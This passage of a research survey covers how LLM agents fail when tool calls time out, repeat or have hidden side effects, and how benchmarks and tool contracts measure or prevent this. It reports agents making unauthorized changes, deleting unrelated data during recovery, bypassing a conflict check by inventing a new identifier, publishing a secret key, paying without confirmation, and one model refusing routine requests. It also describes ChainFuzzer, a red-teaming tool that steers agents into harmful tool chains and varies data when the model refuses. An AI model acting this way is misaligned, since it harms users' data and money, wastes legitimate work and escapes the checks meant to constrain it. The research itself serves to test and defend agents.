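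| What happened to the first request | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models almost always handle the textbook case of a lost reply correctly, but they do much worse when the request is delayed. GPT-6 Astra created duplicates in 25% of the delayed-request runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still created a duplicate, mostly because they allowed for the lag in lookups but not for the slow request.

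When a call is delivered twice, the agent gets no error to respond to, so it has no decision to make. It can protect against the duplicate only by attaching a key in advance. The 74% therefore mostly reflects how many writes in the benchmark accept no key, and would be different for another set of tools.

Li also estimated how much each factor contributed to duplicates. "Contract" here means what a tool offers, such as a key or a reliable lookup. The percentages are shares of the variation that the factors could explain together:

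| Factor | Faults that a lookup can resolve | Faults that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

A separate experiment compared a minimal host with three in everyday use (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The host contributed 3% for the first class of faults and nothing for the second. Hosts can still do damage. When Li added an automatic retry, which many software libraries perform without reporting it to the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

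The instruction to produce exactly one of each action also reduced duplicates. When Li removed it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup can resolve and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests. Most users don't write such an instruction, so duplicate rates in ordinary use would probably be higher.

### Keys, waiting and asking a person

Only two of LIMBO's eleven non-idempotent kinds of write originally accepted an idempotency key. Li then changed the other nine to accept one and left everything else the same. Agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. For delayed requests they fell from 61% to 9%, and for double deliveries from 74% to 7%. No retry that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining problems came from first attempts sent without a key and from two retries in which the agent made up a new key.

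Waiting is a reasonable substitute if the delay has a short, known limit. When every delayed request landed after 90 seconds, a host that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a host that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When software attached a key to every write, 94% of runs were right and the average run took a minute and a half.

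Giving agents a lookup tool can lead to more duplicate writes. Agents duplicated 28% of writes when they could check an up-to-date record and 31% when the record lagged behind, but only 13% when they couldn't check at all. When they couldn't check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who always knew the right answer. Real operators are slower and may have no better information, so the 13% is optimistic. But the result suggests that agents rely too much on a lookup that finds nothing.

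*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposed software that automatically checks the state before allowing a retry. In Li's test, this raised the share of correct runs from 59% to 62% for the weakest of four models and didn't help the other three, which already checked for themselves. A more elaborate version told the model that the software would verify retries. When requests were delayed, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

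A service can also block repeats without a key. In *UndoBench* (2026), simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in all 400 trials on five workflows with no protection. Retrying never duplicated a database migration, because the database's rule against duplicate entries blocked the second attempt.

A system can prevent duplicate actions and still be unable to tell whether an action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, compared several designs by crashing an agent's host at chosen moments. The full design, which combined keys, a durable log of actions and a check with the target system after a crash, repeated no effects in 200 tests, while each of three simpler designs repeated 117. Without the check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the effect, the host couldn't determine whether the action had happened.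 An agent would need that information to tell a user whether a customer has paid, for example. The full design handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

### Which calls are the same operation?

A key works only if the retry has the same one as the original, so somebody has to decide that the two calls are the same operation. The agents in Li's study did this well, but not all models do. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an irrelevant extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models in the same family made no mistakes.

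*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines a failure that can happen without a network fault. Some agents write short programs that make several calls. If a program makes three calls and the third fails because of a programming error, the first two have already taken effect. The agent then rewrites the program and often runs all three, which repeats the first two.

The study used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, so these errors arose naturally. In 30 of 143 cases where part of a program had taken effect, the agent did something harmful while recovering. After weighting, the estimated rate is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Duplicates made up 20 of the 30. In the others, the agent deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of an existing shopping basket, or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The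 agent had not repaired the harm by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases. More than half of the 143 cases come from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and very few from models released in 2026, so the rate for current agents may be quite different.

In a follow-up test, letting gpt-oss-20b label each operation with its own identifier didn't detectably reduce harm. Without identifiers, 6 of 17 runs were harmful, and when identifiers were compulsory, 7 were. The model tended to invent a new identifier when it rewrote the program. In three cases the software reported a conflict with work already done, and the model bypassed the conflict by choosing another identifier.

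The host could assign the key itself, treating calls with identical arguments as the same operation. Trofimov and Novikov checked this rule against the recorded runs. It would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the arguments. But in 30 runs it would also have matched writes that the task needed. For example, an agent that empties a basket after a rejected order has to add the same product again. The rule could also miss a retry if the agent worded the arguments differently. A host that tracks each step of the task can better tell a retry from a new operation, but neither the arguments nor the tool definitions contain that information.

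### Abandoned calls that finish later

MCP's `idempotentHint` covers only repetition with nothing in between. Suppose a customer sets a delivery address to Leeds and the call stalls. A retry succeeds, and the customer then changes the address to York. If the stalled call now finishes, the parcel goes to Leeds. Write A for the first change and B for the second. Then:

```
A; A    = A        idempotence, which holds here
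A; B; A = A; B     also needed here, and false
```

The second condition, which *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) calls retry absorption, differs from commutativity. Suppose A and B each set an address only if there isn't one yet. Their order matters because only the first call sets the address, but a late repeat of A does nothing. A host that delayed every non-commuting pair of calls would delay this pair unnecessarily.

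Overlapping calls can cause harm even when both make the same change. MCP's reference file server labels its `write_file` tool idempotent. The tool overwrites a file by emptying it and then writing the new text. Li paused one attempt just before the emptying step and let a retry finish. When the first attempt resumed, it emptied the file that the retry had saved and then wrote the same text again. The final contents were correct, but anyone reading the file between those two steps would have found it empty. In another test, the old attempt resumed after a newer, longer text had been saved, and the file ended up with the start of the old text followed by the rest of the new text.

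Similar problems appeared with Git, the version-control program. A delayed command to stage a file for saving took effect after a successful reset and staged the file again. Li chose the timings in these tests to show what can happen, and the tests don't measure how often agents encounter such problems.

Waiting for the old call to finish before doing anything else prevents the problem, but only if the call's reply arrives. Li ran nine short workflows in which the reply never arrived, and the waiting rule finished none of them. Retrying regardless finished all nine, but three had the wrong result. A rule that went ahead only when the absorption condition held finished six correctly and left three unresolved.

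Even a normal reply may arrive before the change has taken effect. In a browser test, the tool confirmed a click immediately, but the web page didn't save the resulting change until five seconds later. During that time, an agent that relied on the confirmation would have wrongly assumed the change was saved.

### What software can learn from a failed call

After a failure, a host must choose between correcting the request, waiting, retrying and stopping. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examines how much of that choice the host could base on the call's result alone. Mehan caused 21 harmless failures on ten MCP servers, for instance by calling tools that didn't exist, and judged what a host could work out from each result. The middle column counts only fields with a fixed meaning, which ordinary software can act on. The last column also counts the text of the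 error message, which a model or a person has to interpret.

| What the result makes clear | Fixed fields | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The general kind of response needed | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs fixing | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

In three cases the fixed fields indicated success and the failure appeared only in the text, so a host that relied on the fields would have continued as if nothing had failed.

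The sample is small, and only Mehan classified the results. The sample also contains no timeouts or half-finished operations, because causing them on other people's servers could have done damage. The last row is therefore weak evidence about the failures where a safe repeat matters most. However, the July 2026 version of MCP has no standard field in a failed result for stating that a repeat is safe, so a server would have to put that information in the text or in a custom field.

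An error message can also be wrong about whether the call took effect. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Koul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeated a completed write after a false report that it had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 sent exactly the same request again in 53% of runs, compared with 5% when the report was correct. GPT-5.5 did so in 16% of runs with either report, which suggests it relied more on what it found in the apps than on the report.

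## How are these failures measured, and how common are they?

Researchers mostly test for unwanted effects by running an agent in a simulated workplace and comparing the workplace's state before and after. The simulated services keep their records in databases, so software can copy the whole state both times and list every difference. This is rarely possible with live services, where a mistake could also affect real people.

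### A completed task with one change too many

Suppose a shop's database has three tables, for orders, customers and messages. A customer asks an agent to send order 81 to York instead of Hull and to email her a confirmation. The person who wrote the test permits these changes:

```
orders:      the address of order 81 may change to York
customers:   nothing may change
messages:    one new confirmation to this customer
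```

The agent calls `update_address` and then `send_email`. The developer of `update_address` made it change the address on all of a customer's unshipped orders, which is handy for people who have moved house. But this customer has another open order, number 82, a present for her brother in Leeds.

| Table | Row | Before | After | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orders | 81 | Hull | York | Yes |
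| orders | 82 | Leeds | York | No |
| customers | all | – | No change | – |
| messages | new | – | Confirmation for order 81 | Yes |

A test of the final answer checks the agent's reply, "Order 81 will now go to York", and might also look up order 81. Everything it checks is correct, so the run passes. A test of the whole state detects the change to order 82, so the run fails.

Write D for the set of changes between the two copies, R for the changes the task requires, and P for those it permits. A run passes if:

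```
R ⊆ D ⊆ P
```

The first part checks that the agent finished the task, and the second checks that nothing else changed. Most of the difficulty is in writing P. If it leaves out harmless changes, such as an update to a record's last-edited time, good runs fail. If it allows any change to the orders table, the mistake with order 82 passes.

### Four earlier tests

Trofimov and Novikov studied harmful recoveries in AppWorld, a 2024 set of simulated everyday apps. It has nine apps with 457 functions and the records of about 100 fictional people, according to *AppWorld Challenge*. Software marks AppWorld's 750 tasks by checking the final database against hand-written conditions, as *ProST* (2025) describes. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that these conditions also catch unintended changes.

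Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page gives pass rates of 27% and 47% for two 2024 versions of GPT-4o. By March 2026, the best score on the easier of the two test sets was 91.2%, according to Wizwand's *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal (test)*, which collects published results. A pass requires finishing the task without making a forbidden change, so the remaining 8.8% could have failed either requirement.

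*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) examines hidden dependencies between tools. In one task, the agent has to send a text message from a phone with mobile service switched off. Mobile service can't be switched on while the phone is in low-battery mode, so the agent must turn that mode off first. The software saves the state at every turn and compares the run with *milestones* (events that must happen) and *minefields* (events that must not). If a minefield event occurs, the score is zero.

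Some larger models did worse on these dependencies than smaller ones. GPT-4 scored 69.2 out of 100, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82.6, because it tended to request dependent calls at the same time. GPT-4o scored 84.0, so more capable models did not always do worse. These dependencies were easier to discover than the change to order 82, because a call made too early returned an error.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A run passes only if the final database matches a prepared one exactly and the agent's replies contain the required information. In the notation above, R and P are the same set. Comparing the databases catches every extra change, but works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. To remove ambiguities, the researchers ran each shop task more than 40 times and studied the tasks that agents rarely passed.

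In 2024 GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks and 35% of its airline tasks. For its successor, τ²-bench, Wizwand lists best scores of 100% on telecoms tasks and 75.5% on airline tasks. An agent with a perfect score may still have returned a customer's order without first getting the confirmation that the shop's rules require. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that τ-bench can also check actions and messages, but that the main score for most tasks leaves these checks out.

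In ToolEmu, from 2023, one language model simulates the tools by making up a plausible reply to each call, so there is no real database to compare. Other language models judge whether the agent acted safely and helpfully. This lets researchers test a dangerous tool without building it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in ToolEmu's historical results, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified held up as real-world risks.

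*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) used ToolEmu with newer models, including GPT-5. Qwen3-32B simulated the tools and judged the results, and was also one of the models tested. This setup is weak for measuring composition failures because a hidden effect can occur only if the model simulating the tools generates it.

### How often agents change too much

The best recent figures come from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which ran 11 models on 201 office-style tasks. Agents achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2%. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included such a change, and a test that checked only the goal would have missed these changes.

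About half of the unauthorized changes were visible to outsiders. On tasks where models should have asked a question before acting, they overstepped in 38.8% of runs. The 15.2% figure is probably higher than the rate in ordinary office work because the researchers built traps into the tasks. It includes any unauthorized change, whether it came from a hidden effect or from an agent that plainly did too much.

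Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive for *ClawsBench*. They recorded how the real services respond and corrected the imitations until the two matched in almost every respect. Of the 44 tasks, 20 measure ordinary performance and 24 test safety, for example by asking an agent to clear out old emails, some of which need protection. Software compares the databases before and after each run and gives each safety task a score from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and a negative score counts as an unsafe action.

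The researchers tested six models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5) with four hosts, in 7,224 runs. They also varied whether the agents had instructions for each service and a page of general rules. With both, agents succeeded on 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7% to 33% of runs on the safety tasks.

Kovalenko and Redchych cite the second range as unsafe actions in "7–33% of runs", but it covers only the safety tasks, which the researchers designed to provoke violations. Across all 44 tasks the range is 3.7% to 18.6%. Even this range doesn't measure the rate in everyday use, because more than half of the tasks contain a trap. The individual estimates are also imprecise. The lowest on the safety tasks, 7% for GPT-5.4 with a host called OpenClaw, has a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 15%.

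An agent can also have a low rate of unsafe actions because it does very little. Without the extra help, unsafe actions on OpenClaw fell to between 0% and 4%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks was only 0% to 8%. GPT-5.4's rate is low partly because it refuses some requests, including routine ones.

Tasks that involved several services had an unsafe rate 10.4 percentage points higher than tasks that involved one. Combining tools may have caused the difference, but the multi-service tasks were also more complicated, and the researchers say they can't separate the two explanations. Several of these tasks also contained planted instructions or an impostor, so some of the difference may come from attacks.

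A model's result on one safety test may be a poor guide to its result on another. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four tests, and the agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). None of the four tests was mainly about tool side effects, so this is only indirect evidence about the benchmarks above.

### Searching for dangerous chains

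The tests described so far find only the failures that happen to occur during their tasks. ChainFuzzer, by Wu and colleagues, instead searches an application's tools for chains that could do harm, then tries to trigger each one. It works in three stages.

1. **Finding chains.** Software searches the tools' code for high-impact operations, such as running a command or querying a database, and keeps those that a tool's input can influence. It then works backwards to find tools that could supply that input. Two tools are linked if the output of one fits an argument of the other, or if one stores something, such as a file, that the other later reads. A language model discards chains that make no sense as a task.
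2. **Getting the agent to follow them.** A language model writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain. If the agent skips a step or picks another tool, the software compares the actual calls with the intended ones and has the model revise the request. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.
3. **Checking the effect.** The software puts test data in at the start of the chain and observes whether it produces an unsafe effect at the end. If the agent's model refuses, the software varies the data and tries again.

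Wu and colleagues applied ChainFuzzer to 20 popular open-source applications with 998 tools between them, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. They found 2,388 candidate chains and wrote reliable requests for 2,213 of them. Testing confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. When they switched off the search for chains, they found only 63 vulnerabilities, so testing tools one at a time would have missed most of them.

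The search for chains seems fairly accurate, since the researchers checked 200 chains by hand and judged every link correct in 183. But the results show what an agent can be led to do, not how often it would happen. Agents followed the intended chain only 27% of the time on the first version of a request, even when it spelled out the steps, compared with 95% after revision.

ChainFuzzer also tests only for security faults, in which untrusted data reaches a powerful operation. It would miss the calendar mix-up, which involves no dangerous command.

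### What the comparison misses

An agent can cause harm without changing the database. For example, it might read a colleague's medical note and repeat it in a chat reply to someone else, or put a customer's name and debts into a web search. A test can catch such leaks only if it also examines the agent's replies and the arguments of its read-only calls.

The comparison also covers only changes inside the test environment. A simulated email service can record that an agent sent an order to a supplier, but no supplier then buys materials. The ClawsBench services leave out delays, usage limits and other people working at the same time, so they can't reproduce the lost edits and late payments that depend on these. Even inside the environment, the comparison can miss late effects. If a change takes effect 90 seconds after the call and the software makes its second copy after 60, the copy won't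 include the change.

The comparison also misses temporary bad states. Suppose an agent makes a folder of contracts public so that another tool can read it, then makes it private again. The two copies of the database match, although anyone could have downloaded the contracts while the folder was public. Saving the state at every turn, as ToolSandbox does, would reveal this if the folder stayed public until the next turn. A log of every change would also catch a shorter lapse if someone had written a rule against public contracts.

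### Do any tests isolate composition failures?

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to measuring these failures. It uses a test version of ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment and support requests. The test version has more than 4,000 automatic rules that the agent can't see. In the main example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee who is cleared for both. The first assignment brings the employee's total above three, which triggers a rule that lowers their clearance level. The second assignment then breaks the company's policy, even though both calls report success.

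The researchers gave agents 50 long tasks under two conditions. In one, the agents saw only the tools' ordinary replies. In the other, they also saw a log of every database change that followed each call. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed and, after the slash, the share they completed without breaking a constraint.

| Model | Ordinary replies | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% / 2% | 32% / 14% |
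| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% / 6% | 42% / 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% / 4% | 58% / 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% / 8% | 36% / 14% |

With ordinary replies, agents broke a constraint in 69% to 91% of the tasks they completed, depending on the model. With the log, the range fell to 48% to 62%. Only the information changed, so part of the problem must have been that agents couldn't see the effects of their calls. Wang's AFT-Bench uses a similar design for lost replies and retries.

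The log didn't prevent every failure, perhaps because it can be very long. In one example from the paper, a single update produced 88 recorded changes in four tables. The agents also made ordinary mistakes, such as confusing a person's name with their database identifier, so the study doesn't fully isolate composition failures. The models are about a year old, and the researchers designed the tasks around hidden rules, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current agents fail in a typical company.

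*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) seems to suggest otherwise. It sorted the failures of six models by type and found that calls in the wrong order were the rarest, at 0.6% to 4.4%. It concludes that models have largely mastered tool ordering. But an agent can make every expected call in the expected order and still cause a composition failure, as the agent with the two equipment assignments did. In the strongest models, more than half of the failures were omitted calls. Some of these omissions could also lead to composition failures, for example if the missing call would have revealed a side effect.

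Xie and colleagues' experiment compared pairs of skills with each skill alone. This controls for the combination more directly, but only for chains the researchers had written in advance. To recognise composition failures in general, a test would have to establish that the final state was wrong, which requires a list of permitted changes for each task. It would also have to establish that every call did what its tool was built to do, which requires a precise statement of what each tool is supposed to change. Most tools don't have such a statement.

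## Where can contracts for tools come from, and do they help?

There are at least four ways to get a statement of what a tool changes. Someone who knows the tool can write it, a language model can infer it from documentation and records of past calls, or a program can derive it from the tool's code. Developers can also label their tools' effects and use the labels to train a model. Researchers published work on all four in 2026, with mostly encouraging results. But some of the experiments measured only whether agents finished their tasks, and most of the resulting contracts would have missed the room change in `move_event`.

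### Contracts written by hand

The developer of `move_event` knows that it can change the room and could write that down in a minute. ToolGate, by Liu and colleagues, shows what a host could do with such a contract. The host keeps a record of facts that it trusts, each with a name, a value and a type. If a user asks about today's weather in New York, the record starts with the place and the date. The host then works through these steps:

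1. It finds up to ten tools whose descriptions fit the request and ranks them.
2. It skips any tool whose precondition is false according to the record. A weather tool might require a location, for example.
3. It runs the best remaining tool and checks the reply against the postcondition, such as "the temperature is a number".
4. If the reply passes, the host adds it to the record. If not, the host discards the reply, rules out that tool and tries the next one.

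Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to working MCP servers. They also switched off each check in turn. The table gives the average success rate over three kinds of task, which are navigation, managing code repositories and financial analysis.

| Method | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGate without contracts | 27.2% | 37.6% |
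| Preconditions only | 30.9% | 46.2% |
| Postconditions only | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Both | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| ToolChain*, the best rival method | 34.2% | 51.5% |

The contracts clearly help ToolGate, but its lead over the best rival is small. On the 33 repository tasks, for instance, GPT-5.2's scores correspond to 15 successes with ToolGate and 13 with ToolChain*.

The checks rejected 29.4% of calls, mostly for reasons unrelated to interactions between tools. The model invented a value, such as a file identifier, in 8.4% of calls and got the format wrong in 5.1%. Another 6.3% returned an empty result, which an agent might otherwise have taken for progress. Only 4.1% of calls failed because an earlier step was missing, and 1.8% because the result didn't fit the recorded state.

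A ToolGate postcondition applies to the tool's reply, which may omit some of what the tool changed. If `move_event` returns "Event moved" in the right format, the reply passes, and any record that the meeting is in Room 4 remains. To prevent the mix-up, the contract would have to require the new room in the reply, and the tool would have to supply it.

A contract can also be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, a weather service correctly reports that New York is sunny and 72 degrees, but the postcondition also requires the humidity, so ToolGate discards the answer and calls a second service. This only adds one extra call, but the same mistake could be more serious with a payment tool, because the check comes after the tool has run. If a payment went through but the receipt lacked a required field, the host would, under the published algorithm, leave the payment out of its record and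 try another payment tool, so the customer could pay twice. The experiments measured task success, which wouldn't necessarily reveal a double payment.

The usual objection to writing contracts by hand is that it takes too much work. The July 2026 census found 98,291 tools on remote MCP servers alone, and any of them may change with the next update. ToolGate's results don't show how much work this would take, because Liu and colleagues extracted structured descriptions of the tools from official documentation. The work is easier to justify for a company's own 20 tools than for a public registry, especially if the company starts with the few tools that pay, delete or publish.

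### Contracts inferred from documentation and past calls

*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to write the contracts. Each contract lists the facts a tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk level and, optionally, a cost. The model works from the tool's name, description, schema and documentation, and sometimes from *traces*, which are records of the state before and after a call. Software then translates the model's output into a fixed vocabulary and rejects malformed contracts.

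The contracts tell a host which tool to show the model next. A simplified set for rescheduling a meeting might be:

```
search_events    requires: date        produces: event_id
update_event     requires: event_id    produces: event_updated
```

The goal is `event_updated`, and only `update_event` produces it. That tool requires an `event_id`, so the host first shows the model only `search_events`. Once the search returns the `event_id`, the host shows only `update_event`. This method is called causal minimal tool filtering (CMTF).

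Traces proved important. Several models, given the documentation, described a calendar search as producing a list of events. That description is reasonable, but the contract lacked the event identifier that the next tool needed. A trace shows the identifier appearing in the state after the search.

Babu and Iyer measured the difference using 100 invented tools and 283 steps for which they knew the right next tool. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 had inferred from documentation, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps, no tool in 7.8%, and a wrong tool in the rest. With traces, it showed the right tool in every step.

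They then gave four models 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files:

| Tools shown to the model | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| The five best keyword matches | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| One at a time, using inferred contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |
| One at a time, using the correct contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |

The filter also made the tasks much cheaper because the model processed fewer tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. Only 77% of the inferred contracts exactly matched the correct ones, but they worked almost as well.

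The test favoured traces because they came mainly from correct runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so they were likely to include any fact those tasks needed. Real logs can miss rare behaviour. For example, the calendar changes the room only when the old one is taken, so a hundred calls in a quiet week might not include a single room change. Even a trace that included one would help only if the fixed vocabulary had a term for the room.

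The format also has no equivalent of the delete list in STRIPS, so a contract can't record that moving a meeting makes earlier information about its room out of date.

Inferring contracts reduces the work of writing and updating them, but a change to a tool appears in a trace only after somebody has called the changed tool. The risk labels were also unreliable, matching the correct label only about two-thirds of the time on average without traces. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools, so some manual work remains.

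### When the filter hides too much

An incorrect contract can make this kind of filter hide a tool the agent needs or show one it shouldn't use yet. Even with correct contracts, the calls can do harm if the host has inferred the wrong goal. "Take care of this email" could mean answering it, archiving it or deleting it, and each goal has its own valid sequence of calls.

GIST-CMTF, by Babu and Shukla, adds a step that estimates the goal. If the goal is unclear or some information is missing, the host only lets the model ask the user. Across seven models and 120 tasks, agents succeeded in 97.0% of runs with it, compared with 53.5% when they saw all 32 tools. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 29.2% to 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 97.5% to 100%. On short tasks like these, the strongest models gain little from filtering except lower costs.

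Asking the user mainly solved a problem that filtering had introduced. When the host always acted on its best guess about the goal, agents completed the wrong goal in 19.4% of runs, and asking reduced this to 2.5%. With all tools visible, agents never completed the wrong goal, although many runs failed for other reasons. Asking also produced unnecessary questions in 16.8% of runs where the request was clear.

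Showing one tool at a time could also prevent an agent from checking its work. After moving the meeting, a careful agent might reread the calendar entry before emailing the guests. The shortest path to the goal doesn't include that call, so the filter would hide it unless the email tool's contract required up-to-date room information. An incomplete contract may therefore do more harm in a strict filter than as advice to the model.

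### Effects derived from code

A tool's code is better evidence of its effects than its documentation. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, use a program that examines a tool's code and considers every path it could take. It looks for calls to library functions that access files or the network. In their example, a tool called `write_file` claims to write text to a file, but it also sends usage statistics to another server. The analysis produces a summary of where each input can end up:

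| Input | Written to a file | Sent over the network |
|---|---|---|
| The file's path | Yes | No |
| The text | Yes | Yes |

The last entry shows that information derived from the text, in this case its length, is sent over the network. A misleading description does not affect this result, and the developer can rerun the analysis for each new version. This is a good answer to the objection that contracts may be false or out of date.

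The analysis can't determine which file a call will write, because the model chooses the path at run time. A host that relied on the summary alone would have to reject any tool that might write outside the project folder, which would exclude most useful tools. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox. The host sends limits with every call, such as "write only in this folder", and the sandbox enforces them. A second analysis verifies that the developer has wrapped every operation and that none of the code can alter the limits. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the host also needs technical proof that the server is running the analysed code.

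The researchers tried a prototype on one MCP server in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one scenario, a composition failure, an agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key. Claude Haiku 4.5 published the key in an unprotected session, even though the researchers had made it aware of the file's contents.

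| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases are enough to show that the design can work, but too few to estimate how often it would. The researchers also supplied the right policy for each call, so the host didn't have to detect whether a file contained a secret. Outside a test, a person or a program would have to do that.

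When the analysis cannot determine a tool's effects, it defaults to the worst case, so imprecision tends to block useful calls rather than permit harmful ones, which is usually the better mistake. But this holds only for code the program can analyse. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make effects easier to trace. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would be harder and would probably block more harmless calls.

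It cannot cover shell commands, databases or web services. For shell commands, the prototype keeps all file changes temporary until the command finishes, then checks them against the policy. It also restricts which web domains the command can contact, so no contract has to describe every possible command. Restricting by domain is imprecise, however, because an agent with access to a social network's domain can both read and publish posts.

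The analysis might also miss the room change. If `move_event` sends its request to an online calendar service, and the service's software picks the new room, the tool's code contains only a network request. The host could learn from the analysis that the tool contacts the calendar service, but that was already known.

### Effects declared and used in training

A developer can also label a tool's effects directly. Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which every tool has an effect type, a flag for whether it is idempotent, and a footprint. Each of the four effect types has a rule for the agent to follow.

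| Effect type | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move a calendar event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Send an email or pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

"Destructive" here means irreversible, unlike in MCP's `destructiveHint`, so it includes sending an email. The labels take little work to write, and software can use them to replay a run and find violations without a human or a language model as judge. Agents must also not repeat a write that isn't idempotent.

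Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a mix of public tool-use data and correct examples they generated with the office tools. The model saw the rules in plain words, but by default it didn't see the tools' labels.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar office tasks | 53% | 99% |
| Success on harder office tasks, some of new kinds | 52% | 81% |
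| Success in the shop, whose tools were all new | 74% | 83% |
| Unconfirmed irreversible calls in 547 shop tasks | 7 | 24 |

In the shop, the trained model completed more tasks but was less careful. When a customer wanted to buy something, the untrained model succeeded 75% of the time, while two trained versions succeeded only 21–39% of the time, largely because they paid without asking. If the user then objected to the wording of the reply, the trained versions could pay a second time. Success at changing a delivery address fell from 88% to 38–45% because the trained models no longer read the order first. They seem to have learned to be careful with particular office tools, not with irreversible actions in general.

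Showing the model the labels helped only a little. The researchers added the effects to the tool descriptions and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples so that the model couldn't rely on familiar names. Purchases made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, and unconfirmed irreversible calls fell from 24 to 19, still well above the untrained model's 7. A version trained on pairs of good and bad actions made 5 such calls. However, its success rate in the shop was 16.6 percentage points lower than a comparable model's trained without the pairs.

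Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after training, with counts increasing from 1 or 2 each to 45, 6 and 39. Before training, they completed at most 14% of the shop tasks, so they had few chances to pay for anything. All the models in the study have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and leading models, which are far larger, may generalise better. The simulated user also approved every proposal it recognised, even one to act on the wrong item.

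The study doesn't test false labels, because the same researchers wrote the tools and their declarations. If a developer labelled a payment tool as an ordinary write, the software would accept unconfirmed payments as safe, and training on its verdicts could teach a model to make such payments. Correcting the label would fix the software at once, but the model might keep making unconfirmed payments until someone retrained it. A shell poses a different problem because its single label would have to be "destructive", and the user would then have to confirm every command, even one that only lists files.

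### Proofs before calls

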